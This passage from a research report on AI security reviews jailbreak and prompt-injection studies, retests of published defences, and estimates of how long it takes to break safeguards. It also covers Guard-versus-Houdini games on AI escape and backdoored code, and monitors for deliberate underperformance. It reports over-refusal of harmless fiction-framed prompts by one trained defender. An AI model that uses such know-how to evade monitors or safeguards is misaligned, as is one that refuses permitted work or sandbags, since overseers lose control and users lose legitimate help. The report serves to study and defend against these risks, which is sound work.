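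A stricter test would freeze the finished defender and train several new attackers against it from different starting points. The Go defender that Tseng and colleagues trained in an arms race failed a similar test. The language-model experiments were also short. CoDeL ran for at most 12 rounds and CHASE for three. The attacker's model calls in a full CoDeL run cost only about $20. Outside researchers have since retested many published defences with more determined attackers.

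### The cost in refused requests

A defender can lower attack success by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| Training method | Starting model | Safe prompts answered before training | Safe prompts answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| CHASE, first round | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 44.4% |
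| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.6% |

CHASE and Self-RedTeam started from the same Llama model, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from training. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 8% of safe prompts set in games or fiction. Its attacker had often used fictional framings, and the defender seems to have learned to refuse prompts because of the framing itself. This may partly explain its apparent strength against unfamiliar attacks, since many jailbreaks also use fiction.

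Measurements of the same method can also differ. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for Self-RedTeam's Qwen defender, while Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a rival team's figure of 82.8%.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, training against the larger attacker also made the defender less likely to answer some harmless requests. On a second set of harmless requests that look suspicious, the defender answered 99.2% before training, 95.6% after training against the smaller attacker and 88.8% after training against the larger one. Some of the extra robustness from training against the larger attacker may therefore have come from greater caution.

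Defending an agent against attacks can reduce how many tasks it completes. On the Llama version of the AgentDojo test, CoDeL let through 5.1% of attacks, and three other defences let through fewer. But without attacks, the agent completed 82% of tasks with CoDeL and between 18% and 46% with the other three. Under attack, one of the three, TSGuard, let through only 3.4% of injections, but the agent completed none of its users' tasks.

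## How the size of the capability gap changes the outcome

The training experiments with language models each used only a few attackers and defenders, so they can't show how the outcome depends on the capability gap. Other researchers have measured this by pairing many models of different strengths. The more capable side usually does better, but how much better depends on the task, the target's safety training and the computing power each side uses.

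### Ratings with a floor and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues used 14 language models for their contests between Guards, which try to keep control of a system, and Houdinis, which try to escape it. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. A model's rating in a particular game then depends on its general rating, g:

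game rating = floor + α × (g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂.

When a model's general ability is below g₁, it is too weak to play the game properly, and its game rating stays at the floor. Between g₁ and g₂, each additional point of general ability adds α points to that rating. Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and more ability doesn't raise its rating.

A simple counting game shows why greater capability can stop helping beyond some point. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1, then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. When Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play this game, ratings were flat among weak models, rose with ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning method.

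If both sides are on the sloping part of their curves, the side with the steeper slope gains when both improve by the same amount. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, and each general point adds half a game point for the Guard and one for the Houdini. If both improve by 200 general points, the Guard falls 100 game points behind. Its chance of winning drops from 50% to 36%, although the gap in general ability hasn't changed. With the slopes reversed, the Guard's chance would rise to 64%.

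| Game | The Guard's task | Guards' rating as ability rises | Houdinis' rating as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Rises | Mostly flat |

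Equal improvement therefore favours the Guard in three of the four games. The exception, Backdoor Code, most resembles the work of a monitor that checks a coding agent's output. A Houdini loses that game if its altered program doesn't work, and stronger Houdinis did better because more of their programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to get past the Guards than those from weaker models. Once nearly every program works, Houdinis can't improve any further in this way, so their steep slope may level off.

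The Wargames result is weaker evidence because another language model ran the story and decided who had won. A model that describes a good escape plan might not be able to carry it out.

### Overseeing a stronger model in several steps

A developer may need to oversee a model far stronger than any it trusts. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that the whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances that the overseer, or Guard, wins at each step.

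Suppose both slopes are 1, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The developer wants to control a Houdini that is 800 general points stronger than its first Guard. Dividing that distance into equal steps gives these results:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
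| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance to fail, so four steps work best here. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because a chain would require several unlikely successes in a row.

Engels and colleagues applied this theory to the lines they had fitted for the four games. They estimate that oversight of a Houdini 400 general points stronger than the first Guard succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often if the gap is larger. To make these predictions, the researchers had to extend their lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the study differed by only 274 points. They also assumed that no model would reach a ceiling.

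A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so its high figure is not reassuring. Random play almost never wins the other games. The low figure for Wargames is probably due more to the first Guard's poor play than to the gap, since the Houdinis' rating hardly depended on their ability.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In practice, a model that evaded its overseer at one step would become the overseer at the next, so one early failure could undermine the later steps.

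Developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each round has a probability p of permanently losing control, and rounds are a time τ apart, Engels and colleagues define the half-life of control as

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If a developer runs a round every six months with a 1% risk of losing control each time, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 34 years. With a 10% risk per round, it reaches 50% in just over three years. At a 400-point gap, the estimated failure rates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are all 86% or more, so the developer would probably lose control in the first round.

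### When the target is more capable than the attacker

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured jailbreak success for over 600 pairs of models, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers had removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker used up to four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

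They measured ability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Attack success then follows an S-shaped curve:

attack success = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)).

The median curve, which leaves out a few unusually robust targets, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, about as high as the strongest in the study, the curve implies:

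| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap (δ) | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The lowest predictions are the least certain. With 50 requests per pair, one success gives a rate of 2%, so the sample is too small to distinguish a target that almost never fails from one that fails once in a hundred requests. For gaps below −3.5, the median curve predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that no rate exceeded 20%.

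Safety training can outweigh general ability. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, even when the attacker was far more capable. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Meta had trained one of them on attacks, and that the other three refused too much. Later Llama models resisted attacks about as well as their test scores would predict.

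The attacker's general score also doesn't capture everything that makes it dangerous. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and mathematics. This doesn't establish causation, but a model that became more persuasive might become a better attacker with little change in its overall score.

The researchers also used the curve to forecast human testers' success. They assumed a person's MMLU-Pro score stays at 89.8% while models improve, so the predicted success rate keeps falling. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have needed longer to get past newer models, but they have still succeeded every time.

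### When both sides add computing power

Attackers and defenders can also use more compute on the same models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied which side gains more when both do. It used models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the models classified text, for example as spam or not. Automated attacks searched for changes to a text that would make a model misclassify it. In each round, the defender trained the model on attacks against its current version.

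On the spam task, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2% as the defender trains for longer. The relation has the form

attack compute = constant × (defence compute)^s.

If s were 1, the attacker's success rate would stay the same when both sides doubled their compute. For every size of Pythia model plotted, s was below 1, so doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker. If s were 0.5, for example, and a defender used 100 times as much compute, the attacker would need only 10 times as much to keep the same success rate.

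Larger models helped the defender, because attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defensive training. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. Without defensive training, attacks on a film-review classifier succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

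The value of s describes how the two sides' compute needs grow, not which side uses more in total. An attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute on each text fooled the spam classifiers about half the time. Defensive training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original compute cut the attack's success rate to under 10%. The defender does that training once, but the attacker has to run the attack separately on every text, so after ten texts both sides have used the same amount of compute.

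### How long a capability gap lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it for attacks without its developer knowing. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore indicates how long a closed model stays more capable than the attacking models it may face.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the frontier on this index. Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

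The lag is longer for some skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In its own cybersecurity tests, AISI found a gap of four to seven months for an open-weight model released in June 2026, down from the six to ten months it had measured for others.

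Epoch AI calculated from data up to September 2026 that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months of progress equals 4.7 points and six months equals 7. Epoch AI also measured the gap directly in early 2026 and found an average of 8 points, which is closer to the stricter six-month estimate. The four-month estimate is lower mainly because it counts near misses as catching up.

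Index points can also give a rough idea of what the lag is worth in a contest. Eleven of the models in Engels and colleagues' study have scores on Epoch AI's index, and across them one index point corresponds to about 9 Chatbot Arena points. The last column below assumes a game that is even at equal ability, with both slopes equal to 1:

| Time behind the frontier | Index points | Arena points | Weaker side's chance of winning |
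|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 | 42 | 44% |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 74 | 40% |
| 1 year | 14 | 126 | 33% |
| 3 years | 42 | 378 | 10% |

The 400-point gap in the oversight estimates therefore corresponds to about three years of progress at the current rate, far more than the open-weight lag. A monitor a few months behind the agents it oversees would lose little from the difference in ability. The conversion may not hold for current models, though, because those eleven models scored between 115 and 136 on the index, and the frontier had passed 160 by April 2026.

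The lag also changes constantly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had overtaken it and the date of the matching closed score was fixed. Three earlier flagship releases started between 71 and 130 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, and put it at five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September.

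If a developer stops improving a closed model, open-weight attackers will therefore probably catch up with it within about half a year. Based on the median curve from the jailbreak study, an attacker as capable as the model would then succeed on 31% of harmful requests. As a group, however, developers of closed models have stayed months ahead since at least 2023 by releasing better models.

These estimates may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. But attackers who can misuse a closed model through its ordinary service have no lag.

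### Fixed models and adapting opponents

The jailbreak study and the contests between Guards and Houdinis show how much a capability gap matters when two fixed models meet, before either has trained against the other. An attack method may revise its attempts during a test, but the attacker's weights don't change, and it doesn't apply what it learned to the next target. Howe and colleagues came closer to a contest over time, because their defenders trained repeatedly and the attacks searched for weaknesses in each new version, but their attackers never invented a new method.

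Adaptation can change the result while the gap in general ability stays the same. In the CoDeL experiment, a frozen defender lost more than half of its protection to an attacker whose weights never changed. A model that had practised against GPT-4.1 also beat it far more often than attackers that had not. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve could miss such a jump, because it measures attackers only by their general test scores.

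The curve also depends on which attack methods exist. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted it separately for each method, stronger methods still worked against targets further ahead of the attacker. A new method could therefore suddenly reduce the protection a given lead provides, even if no model had become more capable.

A large capability gap may still slow the attacker's adaptation through disengagement, because an attacker that succeeds on only 2% of requests, even with 25 attempts at each, has few successes to learn from. The target's lead could then last longer than the one-time measurement suggests, unless the attacker can practise on weaker targets first.

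Researchers could measure this by repeating the paired tests after giving every attacker the same amount of training against its target, then again with the targets training too. If the curve shifted without changing shape, the size of the shift would show how much more general ability a defender needs to make up for its opponent's practice. If the curve flattened, a lead in general ability would offer little protection against an opponent that had time to train.

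## How long security defences hold

Real attackers keep working on a defence after its release, but the paired tests used fixed models and so didn't measure this. Other researchers have run malware detectors on several years of new software, retested published AI defences with stronger attacks, and recorded when attackers exploited flaws in ordinary programs. Protection fell substantially in these studies, although some of the defences were never as strong as their first tests suggested.

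### Malware detectors on newer software

A malware detector learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless programs, then classifies new ones. Researchers often tested detectors by mixing programs from several years, training on some and testing on the rest. This overstates the detector's accuracy, because it may have trained on later variants of the malware in the test.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) instead trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. The harmful and harmless apps in each test had to come from the same month, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognise an app's age. Malware also had to make up about 10% of the apps, roughly its share in the real world.

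They scored each detector by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision, P, is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall, R, is the share of all malware that the detector flags. Two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, did much worse when the test respected the order of time:

| How the test divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
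| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide this loss. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, MaMaDroid's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that mix, so the score had almost no room to fall. The same detector would score 0.18 on the realistic mix.

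Pendlebury and colleagues summarise decay with a measure they call area under time (AUT). For N monthly scores f₁ to f_N, it is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of a detector's performance curve, and a detector that stayed perfect throughout would score 1. Over the two years, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. DREBIN beat the deep-learning detector in the first few months, so a company that retrains often might prefer it, but the deep-learning detector is the better choice for a company that never retrains.

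If the scores decayed exponentially from their mixed-year levels, these averages would imply a half-life of about 17 months for DREBIN and 7 months for MaMaDroid. The actual scores could have followed quite a different path. A detector that scored 0.6 every month would have the same AUT as one that fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, but an attacker who could wait until the end would find the second much easier to beat.

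### Evasion and ordinary change

The people who wrote malware in 2015 and 2016 could not have studied these detectors, because Pendlebury and colleagues trained them afterwards. Some were probably trying to evade commercial antivirus products, which may have made their malware harder for other detectors to recognise too. But apps also change for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as new versions of Android and changes in programming practice.

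The backward test, which runs detectors on apps older than those they were trained on, helps show how much ordinary change can weaken detection. Nobody could have written the older malware to evade these detectors, yet F1 still fell by 0.15 for DREBIN and 0.34 for MaMaDroid. The drop was 0.17 or 0.18 larger when detectors trained on older apps were tested on newer ones. That extra loss doesn't measure evasion, because newer training data often includes descendants of the older malware, while older training data includes nothing from families that appeared later.

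The experiment therefore shows how a frozen detector's performance declines when no opponent targets it specifically. Performance would probably decline faster if attackers could query and study the detector.

Regular retraining should help, but an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Retraining also requires correct labels for new programs, which can arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their sample in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A company can avoid some labelling mistakes by waiting for settled verdicts, but the newest malware it trains on will then be about a year old.

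### Published AI defences under a second test

Researchers who publish a defence for an AI system usually report how well it resists attack. Other researchers have repeatedly beaten such defences with attacks designed specifically for them. This happened first with image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 showed that variants of known, simple attacks could break defences published at leading conferences.

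Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, most of the defences let through more than 90% of attacks, and none proved robust. The 12 included Meta-SecAlign, which was later the best of the rival defences in the CoDeL comparison.

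Some individual results are more extreme than the average. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a model's input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, RPO, adds text that its designers had optimised against known attacks, and two automated methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

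Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These counts don't show which defence was harder to beat, because they aren't success rates.

The defences already had these weaknesses when they were published, but the first tests missed them, so these results don't show that near-perfect protection decayed to almost none. Overfitted trading rules fail for a similar reason. The time between a defence's publication and a retest that breaks it mostly reflects how soon someone capable made a serious attempt.

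Initial tests of a defence miss weaknesses because many use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, and a defence can learn to block only those attacks. Other tests use a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget and don't adapt it to the defence. A determined attacker would study the defence and keep searching for an attack that works.

Retests, by contrast, overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it would be to beat. After seeing each defence, they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work, and the defence could not change in response. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas companies often combine several and may suspend an account that keeps attacking.

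The two kinds of test put the attack success rate against Spotlighting at about 1% and over 95%, a range too wide to predict how well the defence would work in use. Where an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying, the retest is the better guide. A developer can find some weaknesses before release by attacking its own model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

### Expert hours needed to break a safeguard

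The effort needed for a successful attack can show progress that a success rate does not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long UK government testers needed to get around the safety rules of two AI systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

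The two systems may have had quite different designs, so the comparison shows the state of the art at two dates, not how well one safeguard held up over time. Seven hours is also only a working day for a single expert. Once found, the attack worked on many harmful requests, and the answers it produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Protection varied even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed to break the safeguards at five hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded, and that person can remove the safety training or switch off any separate monitor. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard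 that remains in a downloaded copy. In October 2026, AISI found that this was effective for open-weight protein models but might not last if someone trained the model further.

Better models don't necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relation, but their attackers were language models that were often less capable than their targets. Skilled people may find weaknesses that those attackers could not. AISI attributes most of the differences between safeguards to how much effort companies put into them.

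Every safeguard in AISI's report failed in testing, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method that produces general attacks against the best-defended systems. As automated methods do more of the search for attacks, hours of expert time will become a poorer measure of how hard a safeguard is to break.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses money instead. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one attack that worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area:

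| Model | Estimated cost of a general attack |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, none found |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, the best result for any safeguard in this record. But many criminal groups could afford $14,000, and that estimate assumes an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful general attacks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says that a model that passed is not necessarily secure. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the strongest safeguards protect the public less while equally capable models have weak ones.

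A test in July 2026 also cannot show whether the same two models would still resist attacks a year later. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and companies replace models so quickly that few safeguards stay in use on leading models long enough for anyone to track how they weaken.

Newer models still differ in how well they resist attacks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, individual attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against the first model and 12 against the second. That difference may matter little if the attacker can automate the attempts, but a lot if the developer bans the account after ten.

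AISI has also begun to attack the internal monitors that AI companies use on their own agents, and it reports that open problems remain.

### The race to patch software

When a flaw in ordinary software becomes public, attackers race to use it before defenders install a fix. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates the average time to exploit, which is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first known attack. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to zero in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts it at minus seven days, which means that the first attack came a week before the patch on average.

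The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a page on a personal website, cites an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws before public disclosure. By that estimate, defenders had at least some warning in most cases.

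Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 serious, newly disclosed flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the average from 61 days to 28.5. These times also depend on how quickly officials learn of an attack and list the flaw, so faster reporting would shorten them even if attackers were no quicker.

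Defenders have not sped up to match. The page by xm4ch1ne projects that the average time to fix a flaw will stay at 55 days in 2026. This is a projection on a personal site, so it is weaker evidence than the attack times, but it allows a rough calculation. If organisations install a patch at a constant rate, with an average delay of m days, the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/m):

| Days from patch to first attack | Still exposed, 55-day average | Still exposed, 27.5-day average |
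|---|---|---|
| 63 | 32% | 10% |
| 28.5 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 91% | 83% |
| 0 or fewer | 100% | 100% |

Halving the time to patch would have cut the share of exposed organisations by two-thirds when attackers took two months to exploit a flaw, but it cuts that share by less than a tenth now that they take five days. When attackers find a flaw before defenders do, faster patching shortens exposure but can't prevent the first attacks, so defenders depend on limiting what an intruder can reach and on detecting the intrusion.

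AI cannot explain most of the fall in attack times since 2018. Mandiant's average had already dropped from 63 days to zero by 2024, and in AISI's tests from early that year, the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks only slightly more than 10% of the time. Rapid7 attributes the faster attacks of 2025 partly to AI and automation, but the number and timing of attacks don't show how many attackers used AI.

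The evidence for a large effect from 2026 onwards is stronger, though it comes from laboratory tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos turned the public description of a flaw into a working attack within hours under controlled conditions, according to xm4ch1ne. According to AISI's report, models released up to October 2025 still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

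The same abilities can help defenders find flaws and write patches. But defenders, unlike attackers, also have to decide which systems need a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and install it, sometimes by shutting down equipment that people are using. If those steps take up most of the 55 days, a model that writes a patch in minutes will shorten the total only slightly.

### Head starts for defenders

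A developer can give defenders time by releasing a capable model to selected security teams first. The teams can use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software while attackers have only weaker models. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious actors being able to use it.

Defenders keep this buffer until the developer releases the model to the public or attackers get an equally capable one elsewhere. Open-weight models trail closed ones on cybersecurity by about four to seven months, so the buffer can last roughly that long at most. It can end sooner if a rival company releases its own model without restrictions or someone steals the original.

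Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can find flaws and get patches installed. Suppose they need two months to find a set of flaws and write the patches, and organisations then take the same average of 55 days to install them. A seven-month head start would leave 6% of organisations exposed when attackers catch up, while a four-month one would leave 33%, more than five times as many.

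Publishing a patch can shorten defenders' head start, because it also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists and roughly where. Organisations that install the patch late can be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. The benefit lasts longest for those that update quickly, and unmaintained systems get none. But a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers obtain the model that defenders used to find it, so a temporary lead in capability can leave a lasting gain in security. That gain would shrink if the next model found many flaws that the last one had missed.

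### Failures that nobody records

Field data leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the most successful attacks are the most likely to be missing. In TESSERACT, for example, Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they left out the apps in between. Malware that evaded every engine was therefore labelled harmless, so a detector was scored as correct if it missed that malware and wrong if it caught it.

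Data on the timing of software attacks have a similar gap, because investigators can date only the first attack they know about. Evidence of an earlier one would push the average further below zero. Spies have particular reason to stay hidden, and Google Cloud describes espionage groups that target routers and other network devices because these usually lack standard detection tools.

Even a longer detection time can be hard to interpret. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) notes that intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and for as long as four months in espionage cases. Defenders may have become slower, or they may have become better at uncovering old intrusions that were previously missing from the data, which would also raise the median.

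A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the detector. AISI used an automated monitor to look through more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. If it caught a share d of cases, the limit would be about

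0.11% / d.

If a monitor caught one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1.1%, and if models had learned to evade it completely, its results would put no upper limit on the rate. Staged cases can provide a rough estimate of d, the share of cases the monitor catches.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many intrusions were missed by comparing two detectors. Suppose one finds 50 intrusions and the other finds 40, including 20 that the first also found. The second detector therefore caught 40% of the first's intrusions. If it caught 40% of all intrusions, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two detectors together found 70, which leaves 30 missed. This estimate assumes that the detectors fail independently, but an attack designed to avoid detection will often get past both, so the real number is likely to be higher.

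Some failures are missing from the record simply because the company that found them kept them private. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British AI regulation. A reporting rule would add those cases to the record, but not attacks that companies never detected.
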